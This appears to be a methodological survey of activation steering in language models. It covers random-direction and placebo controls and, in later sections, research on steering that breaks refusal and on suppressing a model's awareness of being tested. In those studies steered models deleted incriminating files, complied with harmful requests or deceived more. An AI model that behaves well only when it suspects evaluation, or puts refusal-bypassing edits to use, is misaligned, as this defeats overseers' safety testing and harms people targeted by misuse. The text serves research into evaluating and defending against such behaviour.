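Hidden pathways are a particular problem for methods that choose an edit by its effect on the output. Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with visible pathways already in place. On pronouns, the pathways supplied more than half the margin in 81 to 100 per cent of successful edits. On verb agreement, where the models' own signal is stronger, they did so in at most 7 per cent of successful edits in GPT-2 but 47 to 76 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

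Training on the clean model did not fully prevent this. When Liu and Chen applied directions from the clean models at up to four times normal strength, 31 to 77 per cent of the pronoun successes still came mainly through visible pathways. An edit that uses the natural mechanism at normal strength may therefore stop using it at higher strengths.

They also excluded from the search the original direction and the 32 directions along which the activations vary most. The search still found some edits that worked on pronouns, and most of these relied on the planted pathways. Success in such a restricted search is weak evidence that the remaining directions represent the fact.

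In GPT-2, a penalty on unnatural activity in later layers largely solved the problem for the unrestricted search. On pronouns, it cut the share of successes that relied on visible pathways from at least 98.5 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. The penalty did not solve the problem for the restricted search, where at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still relied on those pathways.

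### Looking for hidden pathways in unmodified models

Because planted pathways do not show how often natural ones occur, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to unmodified models. They counted the successful edits that scored above 1. A score above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical margin. They also included the task with Mary and John for every model except Pythia-1.4B.

For ordinary edits, such as whole-vector patches, mean differences and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8 per cent of successes scored above 1 in any model and task. The restricted search produced no such cases in GPT-2 or Pythia, including among its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B when only the clean direction and one other were excluded. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

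Qwen2.5-7B differed only under the restricted search, where, with the same exclusions, 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on pronouns scored above 1. All of them came from edits at the last token and relied on normally active neurons that the edit had pushed out of range. They resemble successes through planted pathways, but here nobody can switch the pathway off to check. Later layers may also react to the clamping, which would make the score misleading.

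The low counts elsewhere are little evidence against in-range pathways, because the test rarely detects them. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 per cent of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6 per cent of those through in-range ones. For Pythia-6.9B, the in-range detection rates were 0.3 per cent on pronouns and 0 on agreement. These two tasks accounted for 1,621 of the 2,232 successes. Even if all 1,621 had used an in-range pathway, the test would have flagged only about two.

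The test also clamps only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions in the sentence.

### Combining validity, distance and clamping

A valid output shows that the edit can make the network behave as the target state requires. It is weaker evidence about the network's own mechanism when a wrong pathway could easily have produced it. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, a pathway only has to change which of two words the network prefers, and some of the edits came from a search that rewarded exactly that. In Othello, the probes' training did not reward changes to the moves, yet the edits produced the right legal moves for about 1,000 different boards. A hidden pathway could hardly do that unless it also contained something like the rules of Othello.

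Distance measures only how unusual the edited state is. A large distance is a good reason to investigate further, but a small one does not rule out a wrong mechanism, since the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism were often the closer ones.

A high clamping score is evidence that the decision depends on activity that does not occur in ordinary runs with the same answer. A low score is weaker evidence against this, because clamping usually misses unusual combinations of activations that are each within range. Clamping also requires ranges from ordinary runs, and no ordinary runs exist for an Othello board that no game can reach. A researcher could take the ranges from games in which a particular square is a legal move, but those games would not show which combinations of activity are natural for the whole board.

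## Random directions as a control when the output is free text

Unlike a sum, a prompt such as "Write a long story" has many good answers. If a steering vector is meant to make a model more flattering, or to fill its stories with quarrels and friendships, no rule specifies which outputs fit the target state. Researchers therefore usually test whether the vector changes the output more than a random vector does.

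### Building the control

To build a matched random direction for a steering vector *v* with *d* entries, the researcher draws a vector *z* whose *d* entries are independent values from a standard normal distribution, and gives it the length of *v*:

$$r = \lVert v \rVert \, \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert}$$

She then adds *r* at the same layer and tokens, with the same strength, and scores the output the same way. Each random vector should stay fixed across all prompts, as *v* does. If she drew a new one for every prompt, effects in opposite directions would cancel and the control would look more harmless than it is. If she searches for the best layer or strength for *v*, she should run the same search for each random vector, as with Karvonen's skill vector in chess.

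In a space with many dimensions, a random direction drawn this way is nearly at right angles to any fixed direction. The cosine between the two is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions. For *d* = 4,096, a common size in models with about 8 billion parameters, the standard deviation is 1/64 ≈ 0.016.

This makes random vectors easy to outperform. Adding a vector changes a score roughly in proportion to the cosine between the vector and the score's gradient. A steering vector whose cosine with the gradient is only 0.05 has 3.2 times the effect of a typical random vector, and a larger effect than about 99.9 per cent of them, even though only 0.25 per cent of its squared length lies along the gradient. A vector computed from real text could reach a cosine of 0.05 for reasons that have little to do with the trait, such as a difference in length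 or topic between the two sets of examples.

A Gaussian draw also doesn't account for where natural activations vary. If they varied mostly within 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would have on average only 2.4 per cent of its squared length in those 100, whereas a difference between average activations would probably lie mostly within them. Later layers may hardly respond to the other dimensions, which would contain most of the random direction.

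Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, show how much a random vector's effect depends on its location. They steered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, and used gradients to find the 4 to 16 dimensions that most affect the choice between the letters A, B and C. They measured the change in the answer probabilities by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 0.69 for probabilities that do not overlap. Random vectors inside those dimensions caused a change of 0.0907, while those outside caused a change of 0.0017 despite being more than twice as long. In 4,096 dimensions, a Gaussian draw would on average have 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of its squared length inside such a subspace, compared with 15.4 per cent for the steering vectors.

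### Stronger random directions

One improvement is to match the draw to the covariance of the activations, so that it is large where they vary a lot and small where they vary little. Gao and colleagues do this by adding up real activations with random weights:

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i H_i$$

Here *H*ᵢ is the *i*-th recorded activation vector minus the average, and each εᵢ is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If the activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, the resulting vector has on average 100 times as much squared length in the first direction as in the second. A vector drawn from a standard Gaussian has, on average, the same squared length in both.

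Another option is to take the direction from real inputs. Some researchers move the current activation *h* towards the activation *x* from another input, which gives

$$h + t(x - h) = (1 - t)h + tx$$

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) points out that the direction *x* − *h* contains the negative of the original activation, which makes the comparison unfair. At *t* = 0.5, moving along it removes half of the original activation, whereas adding an ordinary steering vector removes none. The study instead uses the difference between two real activations other than the original.

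The length of the edit also affects these comparisons. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) started from 1,000 real activations and moved each one in 100 small steps, either towards another real activation or towards a random point drawn with the same mean and covariance. The output changed little at first and then changed sharply. If the sharp change starts at a length of 15 in one direction and 25 in another, the two directions will look equally harmless at 10 and very different at 20. Comparing directions at a single length can therefore make a random vector look much weaker than it would at a slightly greater length.

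The researcher can test the whole method by shuffling the labels "flattering" and "not flattering" among the examples and computing a steering vector in the usual way. For a simple difference of means, this is almost the same control as a covariance-matched draw. The difference between the means of two random groups of *N* activations has covariance 2*S*/*N*, where *S* is the covariance of all the activations together, and rescaling removes the factor 2/*N*. Shuffling is more useful when the method trains a probe or searches over layers, because these steps can find patterns in noise.

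A placebo direction can be a stricter control than any of these, because it has meaningful content and may lie in the same part of the activation space as the edit. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested a similar control in a setting where they could calculate the right output. Their models read thousands of letters from a random process with hidden states. After each letter, a formula gives the probabilities of the hidden states, together called the belief state, and from those the probabilities of the next letter. When the researchers edited the activations at the last ten positions towards a different belief state, the models' predictions moved towards the ones it implied. Inserting a random belief state did not bring the predictions closer to that target, so disturbing the right part of the activations was not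 enough to cause the shift.

### How many draws a test needs

If the steering vector were just another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all the effects. With *K* random vectors, this gives the p-value

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}$$

where *b* is the number of random vectors whose effect is at least as large as that of the steering vector. Even if the steering vector beats all of them, *p* cannot be lower than 1/(*K* + 1). One draw can give at best 0.5, five draws 0.17, and 19 draws 0.05. A study of 50 traits that divides the usual threshold by 50 needs *p* ≤ 0.001, and so at least 999 draws for each trait.

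Testing more prompts cannot make up for using too few random vectors, because it can show precisely that a steering vector differs from one particular random vector but not that it would differ from most others. Testing more models can help. For example, if the steering vector beats five independent random vectors in each of four models, the probability of this happening by chance is (1/6)⁴ ≈ 0.0008.

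Averaging the effects of random vectors can hide how large they are. Inside the dimensions that control the answer letter, Gao and colleagues used ten covariance-matched draws for each comparison. On average, these vectors raised the target letter's probability lead over the source letter by 0.0089, compared with 0.2070 for the matching part of the steering vector. But some random vectors will favour the target letter and others the source letter, so their average would be close to zero even if each had a large effect. The total change in the answer probabilities, which cannot cancel, was 0.0907 for the random vectors and 0.1029 for the steering vector. A Gaussian draw within four dimensions has a typical cosine of 0.5 with any fixed direction, so single draws may well have considerably affected the target letter. Ranking the steering vector's effect among those of the ten draws would be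 more informative than comparing it with their average.

### Steering an answer letter instead of a trait

A steering vector can easily beat random vectors and still control the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues show this with questions about social norms that ask a model to classify behaviour as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. When the vector was built, A stood for "taboo", B for "normal" and C for "expected". A vector meant to make the model judge more behaviour as "expected" could therefore just make it answer C.

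To separate these explanations, they kept the vector fixed and changed how the model had to answer. They compared it with five Gaussian vectors of the same length. For each test pair, they subtracted the random vector's effect from the steering vector's, and then divided the average difference by its standard deviation across pairs. These are the averages over four models and three pairs of labels:

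| Form of the answer | Standardised effect | Range over the five draws |
|---|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 | 4.84 to 5.06 |
| Reversed letters | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| The labels themselves | 5.49 | 5.23 to 5.70 |
| Made-up words | 4.71 | 4.46 to 4.87 |

The ranges are narrow, so the result hardly depends on which of the five random vectors one uses. In the second row, A means "expected" and C means "taboo". If the vector carried only the meaning of the labels, the effect should have stayed near 4.94. If it only promoted letters, steering from "taboo" towards "expected" should have pushed the answer towards "taboo" instead, because the letter it promotes now means "taboo". The effect averaged zero because positive effects in six to eight of the 12 combinations of model and label pair cancelled out negative effects in the others.

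Testing all six ways of assigning the letters makes the pattern clearer. The next table gives the change in the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the source answer, after subtracting the effect of the random vectors. The middle column follows the original letters, and the last column follows the labels' current meaning:

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect by letter | Effect by meaning |
|---|---|---|
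| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The effect measured by letter stays large whatever the letters mean. The original assignment of letters could not distinguish a vector that promotes the letter C from one that represents social norms. Random vectors would not help, because both vectors would differ from a random one equally clearly. Changing the letters works more like a validity constraint, because the two explanations then imply different answers.

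But the vector carries meaning as well as letters. It also worked when the model answered with the labels or with made-up words such as "wug" for "expected". The balance between letter and meaning varies by model and task. Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning more than the letter, and so did the four models, on average, on a different set of moral judgments.

The letter effect enters the vector when the model reads the answer options. When Gao and colleagues took the activations from the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, the letter effect fell by 98.3 per cent. They also built a vector purely from the gradients that favour the target letter, and at the same length it had about twice the letter effect of the steering vector (0.417 against 0.215 in probability). A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence of a trait. Averaging the vectors from all six assignments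 reduced the problem. The gain with the original letters fell from 4.62 to 1.26, while the gain with the labels themselves rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

Multiple-choice scores also conflicted with free-text results. In two Llama-2 models, a published vector for sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) slightly lowered the multiple-choice score, by 0.48, but made written answers 1.11 points more sycophantic on a scale from 0 to 10. A vector for refusal did roughly the opposite.

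### A random direction that changed the stories

Random directions can themselves shift the outcome. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, trained a probe to predict whether the next event in a story would be social, meaning that it changes a relationship or someone's place in a group. They used the probe's direction to steer OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct while it wrote stories, and another language model labelled the events. As a control, they steered along one random direction at right angles to the probe's. Without steering, about 40 per cent of events were social. The table gives the change in percentage points at the two highest strengths, with 100 stories for each figure:

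| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

At both strengths, the 95 per cent interval for the random direction excludes zero. Researchers who steered only away from social events, without a random control, would have attributed the whole drop to the probe's direction, although a random vector of the same length produced a drop about a quarter as large.

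Comparing the two opposite edits gives another estimate of how much general disturbance contributes. Reversing the vector should reverse any effect that depends on its direction, but not the effect of general disturbance. At strength 16, half the difference between the two edits' effects is 20.7 points, and their average is −3.6. At strength 32, the figures are 29.4 and −3.3. Most of the effect therefore depends on the direction, though general disturbance may also slightly reduce the share of social events. The calculation is approximate because that share cannot go below 0 or above 100 per cent.

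The random direction may have lowered the share because any disturbance does so, or because this vector happened to point away from social events. Steering along its negative would help distinguish these explanations, since a general disturbance would lower the share again. Jung and colleagues did not include that condition, and they describe a single random direction as a limited control. The differences between the probe's direction and the random one have p-values below 0.001, but these come from comparisons across stories. A test that ranked the probe's direction against only one random direction could not give a p-value below 0.5.

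The random control also does not show how specific the edit is. At strength 32, steering towards social events lowered the share of events that change a character's inner state by 16.1 points and the share that change the outside world by 24.5 points. An event can have several labels, so a rise in one share does not force the others to fall. A placebo direction from a probe for another kind of event would show whether the rise in social events is specific to the social probe.

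### Random directions that steer well

A random direction usually steers badly because its effect does not fit the task. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, found that this changes when the strength of the edit adapts to the context. Their edit at each layer is

$$h' = h + (c \cdot [h,\ 1])\, d$$

The direction *d* is fixed, but the strength is a weighted sum of the current activations plus a constant. Training on ten example completions sets the weights *c*. The 11 tasks include translating a sentence or writing code in C++ without an instruction to do so. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent:

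| Direction | Strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a probe | adaptive | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Random | adaptive | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| From a probe | fixed | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Random | fixed | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with adaptive strength did better than the probe's direction with fixed strength. Even changing a single neuron at each layer gave between 47.8 and 67.2 per cent.

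This is probably because much of the information about the task is in the weights *c*. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 4,096 activations per token, so training sets about 131,000 numbers. The strength can also be negative, so the edit can push along the random direction at one token and against it at the next, whichever makes the example completions more likely. The edits can also differ in length, so those along a random direction may be much larger.

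A random control therefore has to receive the same training as the edit under test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the adaptive probe edit and a fixed random edit differ by 54.5 points, of which only 14.1 come from the probe's direction. Making the random edit adaptive accounts for the other 40.4, so a comparison with the fixed edit alone would overstate the direction's effect.

Random directions can also carry information about a concept. Hsu and colleagues projected activations onto a single random direction at each layer and trained a classifier on the result. At the best layer for each task, the classifier detected the relevant concept with 87 to 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 98 to 99 per cent for the probe's direction. Averaged over all layers, accuracy was only 66 to 68 per cent for the random direction, compared with 93 to 97 per cent for the probe's. High accuracy at one selected layer is therefore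 weak evidence that a direction is special.

### Fluency and unrelated tasks

Free text does have one general rule, that it should be readable and on topic. Checking this rule can reveal damage from an edit but cannot confirm the intended effect. The same is true of checking the rules of chess when an edit changes only playing strength.

The pilot experiment by Jung and colleagues shows why such a check is necessary even with a random control. They also steered Gemma-4-31B-it, where the probe predicted social events about as well as in OLMo. At strength 16, steering away from social events reduced their share by 23.7 points, to zero, because all 30 stories were degenerate and contained no events of any kind. Steering towards social events had the same result. The random direction produced no degenerate stories at any strength, so a comparison with the random control alone would have counted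 steering away from social events as a success.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and found that damage usually begins before the trait reaches its peak. As they increased the steering strength, the trait score rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 over all trials, compared with about 88 when they asked the model to adopt the trait. The hallucination score was more than 60 points higher with steering than with asking. That result needs particular care, because damage is much less likely to make a model talk like a pirate than to make it write confident nonsense, which would also score highly for hallucination.

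Researchers can include the check in the main score. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) count a prompt as changed only if at least one strength gives the intended kind of answer without degenerate text, and they separately report how many prompts degenerate. But trying many strengths makes accidental success more likely. If each of 12 strengths had an independent 5 per cent chance of changing the answer by accident, 46 per cent of prompts would count as changed.

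An edit can have an unintended effect and still leave the text fluent. At strength 16, the random direction in OLMo lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points, but none of the 100 stories generated with it was marked as degenerate, repetitive or empty.

Unrelated tasks test whether the rest of the computation still works as before. They can also bring back strict rules. For example, a model steered to be more flattering should still answer 27 + 15 with 42. Hsu and colleagues steered models towards one task and measured their accuracy on all 11. Accuracy hardly fell on general instruction-following but fell sharply on some narrower tasks, so a broad benchmark alone could miss the damage. Comparing the loss in accuracy with the loss from random directions is also useful. When the target was step-by-step reasoning, the probe's direction harmed other tasks less than random directions did.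 For the two other targets they tested, the comparison varied by model.

A steered model can score lower on an unrelated task without being damaged. For example, a model steered to be more cautious may decline to summarise a sexually explicit text, which Hsu and colleagues note is sometimes desirable. The researcher therefore has to decide before the experiment which tasks the trait should not affect.

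## Steering refusal and awareness of being tested

Researchers count refusals and harmful actions because no rulebook lists which requests a model should refuse or how it should behave when it suspects a test. An edit can change these counts by altering the intended trait or by weakening something else that keeps the model well behaved.

### Steering along the refusal direction

Safety training teaches chat models to decline harmful requests. The usual refusal direction, *r*, is a difference of means between harmful and harmless requests.

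Pierucci and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a direction of this kind greatly reduced refusals and adding it increased them. The increase is better evidence that the edit is causal rather than destructive, as a gain in playing strength was in chess. Models learn to continue almost any text before safety training teaches them to refuse, so an edit could stop refusals just by disrupting the effects of that later training.

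Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, control refusal by rotating activations. They choose a plane that contains the refusal direction *b*₁ and a second direction *b*₂ at right angles to it. They then turn the part of the activation that lies in this plane, *h*_P, to a chosen angle θ:

$$h' = h - h_P + \lVert h_P \rVert \,(b_1 \cos\theta + b_2 \sin\theta)$$

The experiment covered six models and 104 harmful requests. As the steering angle moved around the full circle, the models changed from refusing to complying and back to refusing. Refusal was strongest at angles opposite those where harmful answers were most common. The effect was weakest in Gemma-2-9B. Accuracy on six short benchmarks stayed close to normal at nearly all angles, except in Qwen2.5-3B, where every score dropped over one range of angles.

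Vu and Nguyen's simplest measure of refusal is a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry". When they rotated every activation, including those that did not point towards refusal, two small models sometimes refused English requests in other languages. A search for English phrases would count those refusals as compliance. Vu and Nguyen also used two classifiers of harmful content, which would be less prone to this error.

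### Random directions that break refusal

Vu and Nguyen also rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) seem to have found the opposite in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Adding random vectors raised harmful compliance from 0 to between 1 and 13 per cent, depending on the model and the request.

The main test used 1,000 random directions in each of three models on the same 100 harmful requests. The vectors were half or three quarters as long as the average activation. Llama-3.1-8B complied in 4.6 per cent of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 3.8 per cent. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1 per cent for requests about economic harm to 13 per cent for fraud and deception. At this strength, Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge benchmark fell by less than 1 per cent.

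A judge model labelled each answer and counted all nonsense as safe, so the 4.6 per cent includes no garbled text. But a model that produced only nonsense would score 0, the same as one that refuses every harmful request. On a single request, compliance in Falcon3-7B first rose with the strength of the edit, then fell as the output became incoherent. A low compliance rate under a strong edit is therefore not evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

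Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features. Many of the most effective had harmless labels, such as "brand identity". Although 817 of the features made the model comply with at least one of 100 harmful requests, the overall compliance rate was 4.6 per cent, the same as with random vectors. This comparison is not exact because the two sets of edits were at different layers. On a single request, with the same layer and strength, the features raised compliance by 1 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. Most of the effect over all 100 requests therefore probably has little to do with what the features represent.

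### Why the random plane did so little

The two results may differ mainly because the edits were of very different sizes. A rotation moves only the part of the activation that lies in the plane. A random plane, like the random subspaces in the relative-clause experiments, contains very little of the activation. With 4,096 dimensions, the part in the plane is typically about 2.2 per cent as long as the whole activation. The largest possible shift, from half a turn, is therefore about 4.4 per cent of the activation's length. Korznikov and colleagues' vectors were 50 to 75 per cent as long as the average activation, at least 11 times the rotation's maximum.

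On harmful requests, much more of the activation lies in the refusal plane than in the random plane, so the same rotation changes the activation more. The random plane is therefore not a matched control. Vu and Nguyen also used a version of the method that skips activations pointing away from the plane's first direction. With a random direction, an activation is as likely to be skipped as rotated.

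The size of the edits may not fully explain the difference, because Vu and Nguyen rotated the input to every attention and feed-forward step, while Korznikov and colleagues edited one layer. Many small rotations could add up. Rescaling the random edits until both methods move the activations equally far would test the size explanation.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. At a compliance rate of 3.8 per cent, a random plane would have made Qwen2.5-7B comply with about four of Vu and Nguyen's 104 requests, which would look like little or no effect on a scale from refusing everything to refusing nothing. Korznikov and colleagues could measure such a small rate because they tried 1,000 directions.

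### Do random vectors work through the refusal direction?

In the forum post *Rogue Scalpel*, a co-author of Korznikov's study gives two arguments against the idea that random vectors could weaken refusal by pointing slightly away from the refusal direction. The first is that fewer than 0.1 per cent of random directions come close to the refusal direction, whereas 387 of the 1,000 tested broke at least five refusals.

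This argument is weak if a small overlap is enough. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured how overlap with the refusal direction relates to safety. They steered six models towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, and recorded the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer. For each model, they fitted

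$$s = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, r)$$

where *s* is the change in the success rate per unit of steering strength. With a simple prompt attack in place, the cosine explained 85 to 91 per cent of the variance in five models and 2 per cent in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The reported p-values imply only about nine vectors per model, but the pattern is consistent.

The slope γ₁ was −193 in the largest model (32 billion parameters). At that slope, a cosine of −0.016, typical of a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, would add about 3 percentage points per unit of strength. This estimate is rough because the random vectors had different lengths and Korznikov and colleagues used no prompt attack. But it shows that a vector can affect refusal without being close to the refusal direction.

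The co-author's second argument is better. If random vectors worked only by shifting activations along one refusal direction, a vector that shifted them far enough to break a strong refusal should also break nearly all the weaker ones. Korznikov and colleagues found only a faint pattern of this kind. A feature that worked on one request usually failed on others, and the most effective feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests.

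A direct test would be to remove the refusal component from each random vector and measure compliance again. Li, Fastowski and colleagues did this with their trait vectors, and the removal consistently reduced the vectors' effect on attack success. If random vectors still produced a compliance rate of 4.6 per cent, they would have to be acting through something other than the refusal component.

Some evidence suggests that more than one direction is involved when steering makes a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes learning a harmful component separately for each of three traits, with cosines between the components ranging from 0.24 to 0.84. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards sycophancy, a fourth trait, raised the attack success rate by 10.6 points. Removing the average of the three components from the sycophancy vector cut this increase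 to 4.7 points and preserved the effect on sycophancy. More than half of the increase was therefore separable from the trait, but the averaged component did not account for all of it.

Refusal may also be easy to break because it depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors for harmless aims, such as producing JSON output, make the usual openings of a refusal less likely and make harmful requests look more like harmless ones in the model's internal state. If the model can refuse only by beginning with the right words, many unrelated disturbances could prevent a refusal.

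### Why evaluators suppress awareness of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in ordinary use. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report Anthropic published with the model, in which the company withheld full results for scenarios about blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. The model often said it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real case.

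Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but a capable model may still detect that a test is artificial. Evaluators therefore also try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested. If misbehaviour then rises, awareness of the test may have been reducing it.

The method is easiest to check on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a 2025 project in which researchers trained models to act differently in tests and in deployment. They then steered the models into deployment behaviour on prompts that normally triggered test behaviour, and vice versa. Because training had fixed both behaviours, the researchers knew what to expect in the original and target states. This is the closest this area comes to having set rules for judging an edit. But an edit that works on a difference created by training may not work on awareness that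 a model developed on its own.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes such an experiment in detail. The researchers chose 14 vectors. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Each of the other four was the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They steered against one vector at a time, at every token.

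The main test consisted of 100 artificial scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to do something clearly wrong, such as deleting evidence. Two other tests covered sabotage of research and financial crime. The figures are percentages:

| Test | Mentions of being tested, no edit | Misbehaviour, no edit | Highest misbehaviour after suppression | Misbehaviour in the older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
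| Main scenarios | over 80 | 0 | 8–9 | about 11 |
| Research sabotage | 100 | 0 | a few | over 40 |
| Financial crime | 10 | 0 | 0 | – |

In the main test, all 14 vectors reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, but some left misbehaviour at zero. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features of the same length as the ten awareness features. These reduced mentions of the test by less and caused no misbehaviour, which is good evidence that a disturbance of that size is not enough to cause misbehaviour. If four of the ten awareness features raised misbehaviour and none of the ten random ones did, that split would occur by chance only about 4 per cent of the time.

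The control has two weaknesses. Anthropic did not match the lengths of the four prompt-based vectors to those of the random features. It also tuned the steering strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without badly degrading the output. A random feature might have had an effect at some other strength.

Anthropic repeated the experiment with 50 longer scenarios, in which another model plays the user and adapts to the answers. The strongest awareness vectors again raised misbehaviour well beyond the range produced by the random features. The edited model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

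### Loss of ability and other explanations

In one of the main scenarios, the edited model deleted incriminating files without first discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made the model take every available action, or may have impaired its reasoning. Steering can make a model stray from its task. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance, compared with about 80 for prompted ones. A model that no longer follows all its instructions might delete a file because the scenario makes deletion the obvious next step.

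A vector may also combine awareness with ethical behaviour, so that subtracting it weakens both. Anthropic considers this less likely, because neither the feature labels nor the prompts refer to good or bad conduct. The results for refusal suggest that labels do little to rule it out. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering towards the trait "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate from 4 to 42 per cent, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues found that this trait's vector tends to point away from refusal. Measuring the overlap between each awareness vector and the refusal direction would be more informative than reading the vector's label.

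The edit could also have changed the behaviour through a hidden pathway. To see whether the features matter without an edit, Anthropic recorded their activity in 1,000 ordinary runs of an earlier version of the model. Among runs where the model did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the view that they play a small role in the model's behaviour without an edit.

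The misbehaviour rate of 8 or 9 per cent comes from artificial scenarios and the most effective of 14 vectors, so it does not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that awareness of tests is not the main reason for the model's better safety scores. Its behaviour also improved in situations that could easily occur in deployment and gave it no way to know it was being tested. Anthropic similarly concludes that good behaviour depends partly on this awareness, and adds that this need not involve deception, because noticing a test could just remind the model of its principles.

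### How much of a rise to credit to the direction

In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of scenarios without an edit, in 12 per cent when researchers suppress its awareness of being tested, and in 9 per cent on average when they use random vectors of the same length instead. Random vectors therefore produce 4 of the 7 percentage points of increase, and only the remaining 3 are attributable to the specific direction of the edit.

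Even those 3 points may be due to chance. If each figure comes from 100 scenarios, the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points. A 3-point difference would be twice its standard error only with about 830 scenarios per condition. If individual random vectors gave rates between 6 and 13 per cent, a rate of 12 per cent would not be unusual. And if a placebo direction for calmness gave 11 per cent, only 1 point would be specific to awareness.

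Discarding garbled output can inflate a rate too. If 12 of 100 edited runs show misbehaviour and researchers discard 20 others as nonsense, the reported rate becomes 12 out of 80, or 15 per cent, instead of 12 per cent. Researchers should therefore report the number of discarded runs next to the rate for every condition, including the random one.

In Sonnet 4.5's main test, the random features caused no misbehaviour, so subtracting their rate leaves the 8 or 9 per cent unchanged. For the harmless features that broke refusal in Llama, the same subtraction leaves 4.6 − 4.6 = 0 points over the full set of requests.

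### Later models

Anthropic has repeated the experiment on several later models, with mixed results. In Claude Opus 4.5, according to Hua, suppression reduced mentions of being tested but hardly changed misbehaviour. Some of the vectors were built from his own team's prompts. Hua suggests that the result differed from Sonnet 4.5's because Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on artificial scenarios similar to the tests. Opus 4.5 had not, so it may have relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well.

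Suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested made the model cooperate somewhat more with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever deploys it, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic suggests that the model may help with misuse more readily in realistic conditions than the tests indicate. Alternatively, checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also check with real users. Mowshowitz remarks that it should not be hard to find out which explanation is right. One way would be to see whether the awareness vectors are also active during real attempts at misuse.

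*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary by hugobowne, reports similar results for Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing awareness of being tested increased cooperation with misuse and had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation. Across six steering conditions, however, more awareness generally went with more misbehaviour, the reverse of the trend in Sonnet 4.5's longer scenarios. Six conditions are too few to conclude much, but they do not fit the simple view that awareness restrains misbehaviour.

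Suppressing awareness of being tested could also lead a model to cooperate with misuse merely by weakening refusal, as random vectors did in Llama and Qwen. Removing the refusal component from the awareness vectors would test this explanation too. Weakened refusal would less easily explain a rise in deception, and Anthropic found a larger rise in deception after suppression in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models.

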